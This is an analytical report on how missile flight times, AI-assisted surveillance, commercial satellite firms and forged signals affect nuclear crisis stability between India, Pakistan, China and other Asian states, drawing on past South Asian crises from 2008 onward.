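Leaders can start deciding only after a launch is detected. Scientific American reports that early-warning radar of a kind India has bought from Israel could detect a missile and work out its course within 110 seconds of launch. China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

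Someone then has to judge whether the warning is real. Geese and turbulent air can trigger false alarms on radar, and unusual reflections of sunlight can trigger them on infrared satellites. American scientists once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false.

The table subtracts four minutes for the alert, then another eight for a check as long as the American one. The distances are approximate and run between cities or regions, not known launch sites. All times are in minutes and exclude powered flight, which would add at most about one minute.

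| From and to | Distance (km) | √(2R/g) | On a round Earth | Left after the alert | Left after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyongyang–Seoul | 200 | 3.4 | 3.4 | None | None |
| Fuzhou–Taipei | 250 | 3.8 | 3.8 | None | None |
| Central Belarus–Warsaw | 530 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 1.6 | None |
| Islamabad–New Delhi | 690 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | None |
| Jerusalem–Tehran | 1,600 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 6.3 | None |
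| Qinghai (western China)–New Delhi | 2,000 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 7.7 | None |
| Shanghai–Guam | 3,100 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Beijing–Washington | 11,000 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 22.0 |

Even the last two columns overstate the time left to decide, because an order to fire still has to reach the launch crews, and their missiles have to get away before the incoming warheads land. Few states have satellites as quick as those China is thought to have. Distance doesn't guarantee time either, because submarines can come closer. NTI gives about thirty minutes for a Soviet intercontinental missile to reach the United States, but only about ten for a submarine-launched missile on a depressed trajectory.

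Short flight times also occur outside Asia. A missile from central Belarus would reach Warsaw sooner than one from Islamabad would reach New Delhi. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia has put nuclear-capable aircraft and dual-capable Iskander and Oreshnik missiles in Belarus, though they found no conclusive public evidence that nuclear warheads are there. A missile would take about ten minutes to fly between Israel and Iran, and of the two, only Israel has nuclear weapons.

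Flight time matters less than which weapons the missiles could destroy. Seoul, Taipei and Warsaw are minutes away from hostile missiles, but South Korea, Taiwan and Poland have no nuclear weapons. The American submarines and silo-based missiles that might be used to retaliate for an attack on Seoul or Warsaw would survive it, so Washington could take hours or days to decide. Losing the American base on Guam would also leave most American nuclear forces intact.

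In India and Pakistan, by contrast, each government and much of its nuclear force are within a few minutes' flight of the other's missiles. Pakistan's longest-range missile, the Shaheen-III, can fly 2,750 kilometres, far enough to reach India's Andaman and Nicobar islands, and a flight of that length takes about 14 minutes. India would therefore have twice as much warning of a strike on weapons at its far end as of a strike on New Delhi, while Pakistan has no territory comparably far from India's missiles.

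### When nobody can launch in time

Launch on warning works only if the alert, the judgement, the order and the launch together take less time than the incoming missile's flight. India and Pakistan cannot meet that condition at present. NTI thinks it extremely unlikely that warning of a launch would reach either prime minister before the missile hit. Even leaders who wanted to act sooner would have to decide after the first explosions.

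That is a grim position, but it removes one way for a war to start by accident. A false alarm caused by geese over the Punjab cannot trigger a retaliatory launch if it will be disproved before anyone can give the order. When an Indian cruise missile strayed across the border in 2022, India gave Pakistan no warning, and Pakistan did not fire back.

Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI say that short missile flight times between neighbours increase the pressure to retaliate against a perceived attack. They also say that states that store their warheads apart from their launchers would take longer to fire, and so run less risk of escalating because of a mistake that AI has made worse. Both claims can be true if the pressure mainly affects decisions made before a launch.

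A government that cannot respond to a missile in flight has reason to prepare before one is launched. It can move its launchers out of their bases so that a first strike would miss them, or mount warheads on missiles. It can also give commanders authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital. All three steps make it more likely that the country could retaliate, but the first two look to a rival much like preparations for an attack. Delegating authority is harder to see from outside, but it means more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

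*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) recounts that India's Cabinet Committee on Security reviewed and approved alternative chains of command for nuclear retaliation in January 2003. In normal circumstances, only a political council under the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Short flight times make it an urgent question who would take over if a strike killed the council's members, but the answer is not public.

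Pakistan's problem is sharper because of the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 to 70 kilometres, designed to stop an Indian armoured advance on the battlefield. The formula gives a flight time of two minutes for 70 kilometres, but the launcher's position matters more. Because of the missile's short range, the launcher must be close enough to the front for Indian troops to overrun it, and a commander there might have to choose between firing the weapon and losing it. That choice would arise only after Pakistan had moved warheads forward from storage, so the danger is remote in peacetime.

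### Who keeps weapons ready

Russia and the United States can launch within minutes and have kept forces on high alert for decades. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's nuclear-armed states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads at high readiness on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Both countries require two independent kinds of sensor to agree before anyone authorises a retaliatory launch, a safeguard called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines and radars then detect the missiles themselves, so anyone faking an attack would have to fake both signals.

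China is building a similar system. The US Department of Defense calls the aim "early warning counterstrike" and considers it similar to launch on warning. China probably launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and its large ground radars can probably confirm what the satellites detect. In December 2024 the Chinese army fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would have to if it were emptying its silos under attack. The department thinks China has likely loaded missiles into more than 100 silos.

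Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, could not corroborate that number from commercial satellite images, although the Pentagon may have had other intelligence. No public evidence shows that the missiles in those silos carry nuclear warheads. The Pentagon also says that corruption in procurement left some Chinese silos with lids that didn't work properly. A missile can't be launched in a rapid counterstrike if its silo lid is jammed, so China's actual readiness may be behind its plans.

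Launch on warning is attractive to China because silos cannot move, and one American missile with several warheads could in principle destroy missiles in several of them. A missile fired from the continental United States would be in flight for about half an hour, which leaves China plenty of time after a four-minute alert. One fired from a submarine 3,000 kilometres away would leave about eleven minutes. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China wants. Its command structure may also be quick, since an American military study cited by Saalman judged that nuclear orders would most likely pass directly from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, to the launch units.

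China's new system also affects its rivalry with India. An Indian missile would take around twelve minutes to fly the distance of about 2,000 kilometres from New Delhi to one of the new silo fields, near Hami in western China. China could in principle launch on warning of an Indian attack, but it would have little time to confirm the warning. If China put warheads on the missiles in its silos, Indian planners would have to worry that a false alarm could trigger a Chinese launch. Kristensen and Korda think China still stores the vast majority of its warheads away from their launchers, which would limit that danger for now.

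India's practice of keeping warheads separate from missiles is changing at sea. Kristensen and Korda think India may have begun putting about a dozen warheads on a single submarine for occasional patrols. India's World explains that warheads and missiles can be kept apart on land by choice, but a submarine that had to surface in a crisis to assemble its weapons would lose its concealment. India commissioned a third missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, in April 2026, and StratNews Global quotes a source who says three are enough to keep one at sea at all times. On land, India has begun to seal missiles in canisters, which makes it harder to keep the warhead separate.

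Analysts dispute how much this means. CAPSS (2026), a think tank in New Delhi, objects that people generally understand a "deployed" weapon as one ready for immediate use, and that press reports confuse high alert with the normal operation of a submarine. The objection to the word is fair, because a submarine on patrol can have warheads aboard without being on orders to fire at once. There is also less pressure to launch quickly from a hidden submarine than from a known silo. But Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said the estimate vindicated his view that India had abandoned its relaxed posture. South Asian Voices (2026) judges that India's changes are mainly a response to China but inevitably alarm Pakistan.

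Kristensen and Korda describe Pakistan's sea-based weapons as still in development and testing. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* describes the Babur-III, Pakistan's submarine-launched cruise missile, as operational since 2018, and notes that Pakistan commissioned its first Hangor-class submarine in April 2026. The disagreement is partly about when a tested missile counts as a usable force. If Pakistan starts sending nuclear weapons to sea, it will face the same pressure as India to join warheads and missiles in peacetime.

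North Korea deals with short warning by threatening retaliation in advance. Its law of September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system. South Korean missiles could reach Pyongyang in under four minutes, so Kim Jong Un could not count on having time to give an order. The law is meant to persuade Seoul and Washington that killing him would not prevent retaliation. It does not specify how the strike would be launched. A machine might fire the missiles when it loses contact with the leadership or, perhaps more plausibly, officers might act on sealed orders. Kristensen and Korda count no North Korean warheads as deployed, which suggests that in normal times someone would have to fit warheads to missiles before a launch.

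### Whether AI adds minutes or takes them away

AI can change how long people take to assess a missile warning, though not how long the missile takes to arrive. Sethi (2026) writes in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that software that quickly gathers and compares data from many sensors could give leaders a fuller picture and more time to think. But the same speed could also raise the tempo of a conflict and push leaders into deciding sooner. Sethi notes that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

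Some Chinese researchers have stressed AI's benefits. According to Saalman, researchers at Tsinghua University argued in a 2018 report that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information, and an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in a 2022 paper that AI could make early warning more reliable. The Tsinghua researchers also argued that if AI helped the United States track mobile missile launchers, the owners of those launchers would feel more pressure to fire first. Another Chinese scholar worried that leaders would doubt an opaque system's advice in an emergency, whereas the more familiar fear is that they would trust it too much.

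By the table's figures, if software cut the check from eight minutes to one, an Indian government facing a missile from western China would have nearly seven minutes left after a four-minute alert, instead of none. New Delhi would have about a minute and a half to respond to a missile from Islamabad. That would rise to more than three and a half minutes if India's radar, with its 110-second detection time, replaced the four-minute alert and the warning reached the prime minister at once.

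Those minutes could help leaders reach shelter or call the other side. But an improvement that looks purely defensive could also make launch on warning seem feasible. If India or Pakistan then kept missiles ready to launch in the extra time, a false alarm could lead to a launch that the region's short distances now make impossible. Neither country has announced such a plan, and the warning network it would require is expensive.

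AI could also reduce the time to decide before any missile is launched. Sethi writes that automatic target recognition shortens the delay between finding a target and attacking it. A state that believes its rival can find its launchers within minutes will want to disperse them earlier in a crisis, even if it is wrong about the rival's capability. Sethi thinks deterrence is still partly protected, because no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon, however good its software.

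### How long a forgery can last

Short flight times make it harder to provoke a launch with a false missile track. The track is exposed as false when no missile arrives, which takes three or four minutes on a 200-kilometre path and about half an hour on an intercontinental one. The deception works only if the target receives the warning, believes it and fires within that time. If someone faked a Pakistani missile on Indian radar, the track would probably end before the prime minister heard about it.

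If an attack on China or the United States were forged, either country would have time to respond before the apparent missiles were due to land. Both have, or are building, forces that can respond that quickly. The long flight times also allow more checks, and the countries' paired sensors make an attack much harder to forge. If a false track appeared to start at sea, the target would also have to determine whose submarine had fired, a problem Kahn raised in 1962. The United States, Russia, China and India all operate ballistic-missile submarines, so a warning system may correctly track a missile from the ocean without showing who fired it.

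In South Asia, a forger would do better to fake preparations for a launch than the launch itself. A fake launch would be exposed after six minutes, when no missile arrived, but fake images of Pakistani crews loading warheads could remain credible for longer. India would have hours or days to check the images, but might move its own forces in the meantime. Pakistan would then see real Indian preparations without having made any itself. If both sides then joined warheads to missiles and delegated authority to fire, they would lose much of the protection that separate storage gives them, and their forces would be able to respond to a later false alarm.

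If North Korea's law means that officers have orders to fire when an attack destroys the command system, an intruder who cut their communications during a real crisis might not need to fake a missile. The officers would have to work out whether Pyongyang was silent because the leader was dead or because the link was broken. Sethi proposes air-gapping launch commands, which means keeping them physically disconnected from early-warning and decision-support systems. This would prevent a corrupted warning system from sending a launch order by itself, but it would not help an officer who already has standing orders to fire and is trying to interpret the silence.

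## Unequal AI capabilities across the two regions

A government that fears its launchers are at risk, or has just received a forged video, depends on its own means of finding out what is happening. Those means vary greatly across the two regions. Public information about them comes from official announcements, outside estimates and rivals' claims about one another.

### Programmes, satellites and computing power

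The most detailed figures on China's surveillance satellites come from the United States, China's main rival. According to the US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026), China had 1,506 payloads in orbit in mid-2026, and its military could use more than 510 satellites capable of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). The US Department of Defense counted more than 359 ISR satellites in January 2024 and another 67 launched that year, but gave the new total as more than 500. The two counts add up to about 426, so the total probably uses a wider definition. The department also reports that China is fielding satellites that automatically detect and track objects from low orbit. American agencies have an interest in stressing Chinese strength when they ask Congress for money, so their reports are best read as a rival's claims.

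The other Asian satellite fleets are far smaller. India's government approved 52 more surveillance satellites in October 2024. South Korea launched its fifth military reconnaissance satellite in November 2025. North Korea put its first into orbit in November 2023 and lost the next in a failed launch six months later.

Indian and Pakistani officials have said more about organisations and exercises than about results. Sahar Khan's *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026) describes the Defence AI Council that India created in 2019 under its defence minister. It also describes India's automated air defences, AI-assisted intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and tests of loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. Pakistan's air force has its own AI research centres, and in February 2026 it completed an exercise called Golden Eagle, in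 which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones. In *The Militarisation of AI and Evolving Nuclear Doctrines in South Asia*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the Pakistani academic Dalir Khan judges that Pakistan is at an earlier stage than India and relies on China for drones.

Japan's defence ministry adopted its first AI policy in July 2024 and included target detection among its priorities. North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI, a claim outsiders cannot check.

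Military AI budgets are hard to compare. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, while India set aside about a billion rupees a year (roughly $12 million) for its defence AI agency's projects. The thousandfold difference partly reflects what each figure covers, since the American one includes drones and other vehicles and the Indian one is for a single agency. China publishes no figure for military AI, but a Washington consultancy has estimated that it now spends more each year than the United States on military equipment of all kinds, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

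The evidence on computing power comes largely from people with a stake in export policy. The Pentagon told Congress in late 2025 that China was catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). In *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, Nellis (2026) reported a congressman's allegation that the American chipmaker Nvidia gave the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek extensive technical help. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, told The Wire China that the country already has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use".

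Outsiders can check warhead numbers better than AI capabilities because they can count silos and launchers in satellite pictures, which don't show targeting software.

### The fear of being tracked

India, Pakistan, China and North Korea all put many of their missiles on vehicles so that an enemy cannot find and target them. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Yale emeritus professor Paul Bracken (2026) argues that this protection is failing. He says that aircraft carriers, submarines, groups of leaders and many missiles could not be reliably tracked until recently. He thinks AI can now track and help destroy them by combining space-based sensors, drones, computer vision and hacked phones.

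Bracken explains the method by comparing it to the phone apps that American car insurers offer customers a discount for using. The app records where a customer drives, how fast the car pulls away from a red light and how many left turns it makes. From this the insurer builds up a pattern of life, which lets it tell a parent from a teenager at the wheel and see how someone's driving changes after two hours in a pub. Analysts applying the same method to a missile unit would look for habits, such as which phones go silent before an exercise or which fuel lorries leave the base together, and would not need any single picture to show the missile.

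The analogy is imperfect because drivers install the app voluntarily, while missile crews are trying to hide. Bracken also writes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a counter. For example, the US Space Force reports that Russia has already given five of its missile divisions a laser, Peresvet, that can mask their movements by blinding satellites. The US Department of Defense thinks China is probably developing jammers against radar satellites.

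A searcher relying on satellites alone would have to cover roughly the area a launcher could reach between pictures. For a launcher moving at speed v, with time t between pictures, that is a circle of area π(vt)². Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company, says its Jilin-1 satellites can revisit any spot on Earth 38 to 40 times a day, or about every 37 minutes. In that time a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could go about 25 kilometres, leaving about 1,900 square kilometres to search. A picture every five minutes would cut that to about 35 square kilometres.

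Chang Guang's revisit rate applies to a spot chosen in advance. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), written by a team made up mostly of the company's engineers, reports that the fleet covers the whole globe six times a year. Such a fleet is much better at watching a known garrison than at finding a launcher that has already left it. Roads narrow the search for the launcher, but darkness and cloud make it harder.

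Launchers are also hard to tell apart from lorries. Suppose 20 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 lorries of similar size, and software spots 99% of the launchers but mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It will flag about 20 launchers and 100 lorries, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. Bracken's method of combining sources is meant to overcome this problem, since a lorry mistaken for a launcher would seldom also carry a missile crew's phones.

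To disarm a rival, an attacker has to destroy every launcher. If it finds and destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all n is pⁿ.

| Launchers | p = 90% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

A small force is much easier to disarm than a large one, which is one reason better tracking encourages states to build more missiles. The table also shows that the risk depends heavily on p, which the owner of the launchers cannot observe. A government with 20 launchers that puts its rival's p at 90% would estimate about one chance in eight of losing them all. At 99%, the estimate rises to more than four chances in five. Sahar Khan similarly argues that AI can affect nuclear stability in South Asia even if it is kept out of nuclear command, because changing what leaders believe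 about the survival of their forces is enough.

A government that fears its launchers are being tracked, like one facing a short missile flight time, has reason to disperse them or delegate launch authority early. A third party could exploit that fear without faking a missile attack. It might leak a real or fake map that appeared to show where the weaker side's launchers were hidden. The weaker side would then move them, and its rival would see an actual dispersal.

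It is uncertain how far any Asian state is hunting another's launchers. In a study published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2020), Bracken wrote that the United States was looking for missiles in North Korea and elsewhere, while China concentrated on ships and aircraft. More recently, Defense.info's *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives* quotes him calling other countries' nuclear weapons, including those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, the most important targets for China. The Space Force's account fits his earlier description better, since it stresses China's growing ability to find American carriers and air wings. North Korea's fear of being tracked therefore has a firm basis, while India's fear of being tracked by China rests more on what Chinese satellites could do than on evidence of what they are doing.

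### Borrowed satellites

A weak state can also buy or borrow capable sensors, as the 2026 war between the United States and Iran showed. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases in Middle East* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards acquired a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B, in 2024 and used it to watch American bases before and after striking them. China's foreign ministry denied the report. The sale reportedly included ground control from China, which Tom's Hardware points out makes the service harder to attack. Israel had reportedly hit satellite ground stations in Iran, but cutting off TEE-01B in the same way would have required striking China.

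A patron that supplies its ally with targeting data can become a party to the war. If China gave Pakistan live targeting data in a war with India, as Indian officers say it did in May 2025, India could accept the losses, jam or attack Chinese satellites, or hit Pakistan harder to end the war quickly. Either of the last two responses could widen the war. In a Korean war, American satellites would help guide South Korean missiles, so North Korea would have little reason to treat the United States and South Korea as separate enemies.

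Russia has already claimed the right to act on this reasoning. The U.S. Space Force reports that Russia told international regulators in 2025 that it considered European satellites that help Ukraine's army "legitimate targets". In May 2026, Russia moved four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses.

The American response to Chinese imagery was milder. On 17 July 2026 Iranian missiles killed three American soldiers at an air base in Jordan. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satellite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*, US officials later told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution pictures of the base from Chinese sources before and after the strike. The officials did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement, and Beijing denied that Chinese companies supply such material. The White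 House said no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets. Washington imposed sanctions on companies and raised the matter with Chinese officials, but the two presidents still planned to meet in September. The war did not spread to China even though soldiers had died, which counts against the idea that a patron is easily drawn into a war when another state uses its sensors. But the United States had strong reasons to avoid a second war, and a state that thought its nuclear forces were the target might be less restrained.

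Lending sensors to a state already at war is assistance. Lending them is catalytic only if it starts a war or makes one nuclear. A patron could cause either outcome more subtly by choosing which images to share with a client that depends on its satellites. For example, it could pass on images of a rival's launchers leaving their garrison and withhold images of them returning.

### Weak forensics

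A state without good forensic tools is easier to deceive, especially if it doesn't know its tools are poor. Suppose half the videos reaching two governments in a crisis are fake. One government's software catches 95% of fakes and the other's catches 60%, and neither ever rejects a genuine video. About 5% of the videos that pass the first government's check are fake, compared with 29% for the second. The second government could still avoid trouble by treating a pass as weak evidence rather than proof.

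Synthetic audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert and fabricated satellite images of wrecked airfields spread in South Asia in May 2025, according to writers for the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body. They argue that a fake only has to create enough doubt to make caution look weak.

Drone attacks can also be hard to attribute. Sahar Khan notes that it has become easier to recognise which models each country flies, such as India's Israeli-made Herons and Pakistan's Turkish TB2s and Chinese CH-4s, but that launch sites are often hidden or disputed. Other countries have bought the same drones, so an outsider with a CH-4 could pass for Pakistan. In cyberspace, hackers can work through other people's devices, so an investigator may trace an intrusion to an uninvolved household. The US Department of Defense reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers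 infected a network of 200,000 devices around the world in 2024, including home routers, and that such networks help them to evade attribution.

Some states will ask a patron who attacked. Pakistan might ask China, or South Korea might ask the United States, and the patron would have its own interest in whom its client blamed.

### Companies as a third party

Before 2026, discussions of catalysis focused mostly on states, terrorists and hackers. The Iran war added companies that sell intelligence to this list. MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to analyse satellite images, flight data and shipping data. Around the start of the war, its images spread on Chinese and Western social media. They showed two American carrier groups in transit and the number and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese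 firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*.

The companies' claims went well beyond those pictures. MizarVision says it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time", but a person familiar with its platform told the newspaper that it has no real-time access to American imaging satellites. Jing'an Technology, also from Hangzhou, posted what it called a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers, and later deleted it. American officials doubted that any such company could break into those communications. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that the companies' boasts were one way of dealing with pressure on Chinese intelligence.

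The U.S. government's accusations differ by company. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 8 May, accuses MizarVision only of publishing images. It accuses The Earth Eye, the company behind TEE-01B, of providing imagery to Iran, and Chang Guang of photographing military sites in response to Iranian requests. How much AI contributed to any Iranian strike is unknown. In December CNBC reported that Chang Guang had trained an image-recognition model on Nvidia chips. Israel National News' *Nvidia chips linked to Iranian satellite intelligence targeting US forces* (2026) presented the technology as having helped Iran find targets, but The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that the available records do not establish that Iran used the model.

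A company of this kind could start a crisis without wanting one. If it posted labelled pictures of Pakistani launchers leaving their garrison, an Indian government that had privately seen the movement and decided to wait would face public demands to act. The demands would be just as strong if the software had mistaken a convoy of fuel lorries for launchers. Deterrence would do little to stop the company, because its motive would be publicity. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that one of the sanctioned companies used the American sanctions in a recruitment advertisement. A government can also use such a company to avoid responsibility. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the Inquirer that China can disclaim what nominally private companies do even when the state directs them.

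Washington has asked satellite companies to restrict access to images of the Middle East, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports, but it has much less influence over Chinese suppliers. The restrictions also weaken crisis stability, because independent commercial images are among the quickest ways to expose a forgery.

### Reasons to expect less from the gap

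A large and obvious gap in AI capabilities may prevent a war. A government that knows it would lose has good reason to back away from a provocation, whereas two evenly matched rivals may each expect to win. Nuclear weapons also limit what the stronger side can do with its lead. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani observed in an interview with 80,000 Hours that states have found it hard to impose their wishes on nuclear-armed rivals, who might retaliate. This argument is strongest when the weaker side trusts its second-strike capability, which better tracking of its nuclear forces would undermine.

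The gap in software may also be closing faster than the gap in hardware. Chang Guang's engineers trained their models on 16 Nvidia chips over 150 days, or 57,600 chip-hours, which would cost about $115,000 at an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour. The models learned from 15 million satellite pictures that nobody had to label by hand, and Yi and colleagues said they would publicly release the code and trained models. India and Pakistan could both afford such a project, so a weaker state may be able to catch up in software. The pictures are more expensive, since they came from a fleet of more than 100 satellites. Iran's purchase suggests that a poorer state can overcome this obstacle too, if it finds a willing seller.

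A further objection is that an American lead in AI could matter more than any difference between India and Pakistan, because Russia and the United States keep forces on high alert and China is moving that way. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that to disarm Russia or China, an attacker would have to track mobile launchers in real time, score almost direct hits on silos and perhaps shoot down any missiles that survived. The last task is far beyond present defences. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, puts the American stock at 44 interceptors with a 55% chance of success each, enough to stop about 24 warheads if every interceptor had its own target. It also notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker would need to track them only after an alert. An American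 lead in tracking would therefore begin to matter when a warning sent the launchers out.

Leaders in Moscow or Beijing could worry that Washington might think a disarming strike would succeed, even if they do not think so themselves. Russia and China, unlike India and Pakistan, could also launch on a false alarm. On this argument, the dangerous gap in AI capabilities is the one in East Asia. The gap in South Asia matters mainly through its effect on whether states disperse their weapons and delegate launch authority.

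### Ownership and use

A count of satellites or research centres cannot show whether an analyst's finding reaches a commander in time, or whether the commander believes it. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) addresses a similar problem in assessing China's armed forces, which have not fought a major war since 1979. Because inventories could not show how Chinese units perform, it relies partly on first-hand accounts from American, Indian, Japanese, Taiwanese and other officers who had dealt with them at sea, in the air and on land.

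MizarVision says it followed the American build-up "months in advance" of the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and China had hundreds of satellites overhead. Yet analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the operation caught Beijing off guard. Satellite images of the ships had not revealed what the American president would decide.

Counts also do not show whether a country has connected its surveillance software to its nuclear planning. India may be able to track some Pakistani launchers but have no plan to attack them, or it may have a plan but software that does not work. Pakistani officers deciding whether to disperse their missiles cannot tell which is true, so it is prudent for them to assume that the satellites, the software and the plan all exist and work.

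## The record of South Asian crises, 2008 to 2026

India and Pakistan have had to act on doubtful signals several times since 2008, which provides some evidence of how governments respond to them. For each of the four main cases, the table lists the possible third party, the signal that reached the two governments, the time they had or took to check it, and what kept the crisis from escalating.

| Crisis | Possible third party | Signal | Time to check | What limited it |
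|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | The Mumbai gunmen, then a hoax caller | A telephoned threat of war | Hours, by one account | India's denial, and no Indian attack |
| February 2019 | The Pulwama bomber's group | A bombing, then air raids | 12 days from bombing to reprisal | A freed pilot and American calls |
| March 2022 | None | One unarmed Indian missile | Two days until India's public admission | Pakistan waited |
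| May 2025 | The Pahalgam gunmen | A massacre, then drones and missiles | 15 days from massacre to reprisal | American calls, a hotline and military losses |

### The hoax call of 2008

Gunmen killed about 170 people in Mumbai over three days in November 2008, and India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. Cockburn (2008) recounts in *Pakistan on full military alert after hoax call* that late on 28 November a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened him with war. Zardari put the air force on alert. He also rang Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, and asked her to intervene, according to a press report quoted by the political scientist Chris Blattman. A Reuters dispatch carried by RFE/RL reported that the air force stayed on its highest alert for the next 24 hours.

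The two governments disagreed about where the call came from. Pakistan's information minister said the caller had used a verified number at India's foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). Indian officials replied that a caller can fake a number. Mukherjee said he had learned of the conversation from "third countries". He said in a statement quoted in The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008) that he had spoken to Zardari only once, in May.

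A year later, Pakistani investigators offered an explanation that accounts for most of these details. According to Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*, they identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in prison for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Using a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card, Sheikh first rang Mukherjee's office and said he was Pakistan's president. The Indian operator didn't put him through, and officials began to check. Sheikh then rang Zardari and Pakistan's army chief, this time posing as Mukherjee. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him. The investigators thought the call from the Indian ministry's number was India's own check on the first hoax. If so, that check helped make Sheikh's calls as Mukherjee seem genuine.

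This is the closest known case to deliberate catalysis between nuclear-armed states, and it resembles the "double-sided" attack that Johnson imagined in 2021. Sheikh waited for a crisis that others had begun, as a forger should in theory. Two of the three governments he tried to fool stopped him with routine checks.

The explanation comes from unnamed investigators. Pakistan's military spokesman found it unbelievable, and nobody established whether Sheikh was acting alone or for Lashkar-e-Taiba. The investigators said they had worked out what happened within hours, and intelligence officers raided the jail the next morning. Yet Pakistan's information minister was still defending the call as genuine more than a week later, and the agencies filed the findings as secret. A government can therefore discover that a call is fake in time to avoid a war but leave its public believing it was real.

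Sheikh did not need AI to impersonate Mukherjee. A cloned voice would have helped him little, because Zardari had spoken to Mukherjee only once and could hardly have known his voice well. Cloning is more dangerous when the victim knows the person being impersonated and treats a familiar voice as proof of identity. Calling back on a known number defeats impostors whether or not they use a cloned voice.

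### Balakot and the stray missile

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called a training camp near the Pakistani town of Balakot. The next day Pakistan launched an air raid on the Indian side of Kashmir, shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, whom it sent home on 1 March. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a study of the May 2025 conflict by the political scientist Christopher Clary, treats the 2019 clash as the first use of air power by one nuclear-armed state on another's territory.

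Much of the false information came from the two governments. India said it had killed a very large number of militants, but commercial satellite pictures showed the buildings at the site still standing. Pakistan's military spokesman announced the capture of two pilots and later corrected the number to one. Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters during the raid, and the head of the air force did not admit this until October.

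Some of these falsehoods may have helped to end the crises. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) lists "face-saving narratives" among the things that have let India and Pakistan step back in the past. In 2019 India could tell its voters that it had punished the militants, while Pakistan could tell its own that the bombs had hit nothing. An accurate and widely believed account of the damage would have embarrassed one of them. A tool that quickly exposes false claims is useful against a hoax caller, but it could also discredit a story that lets a government back down.

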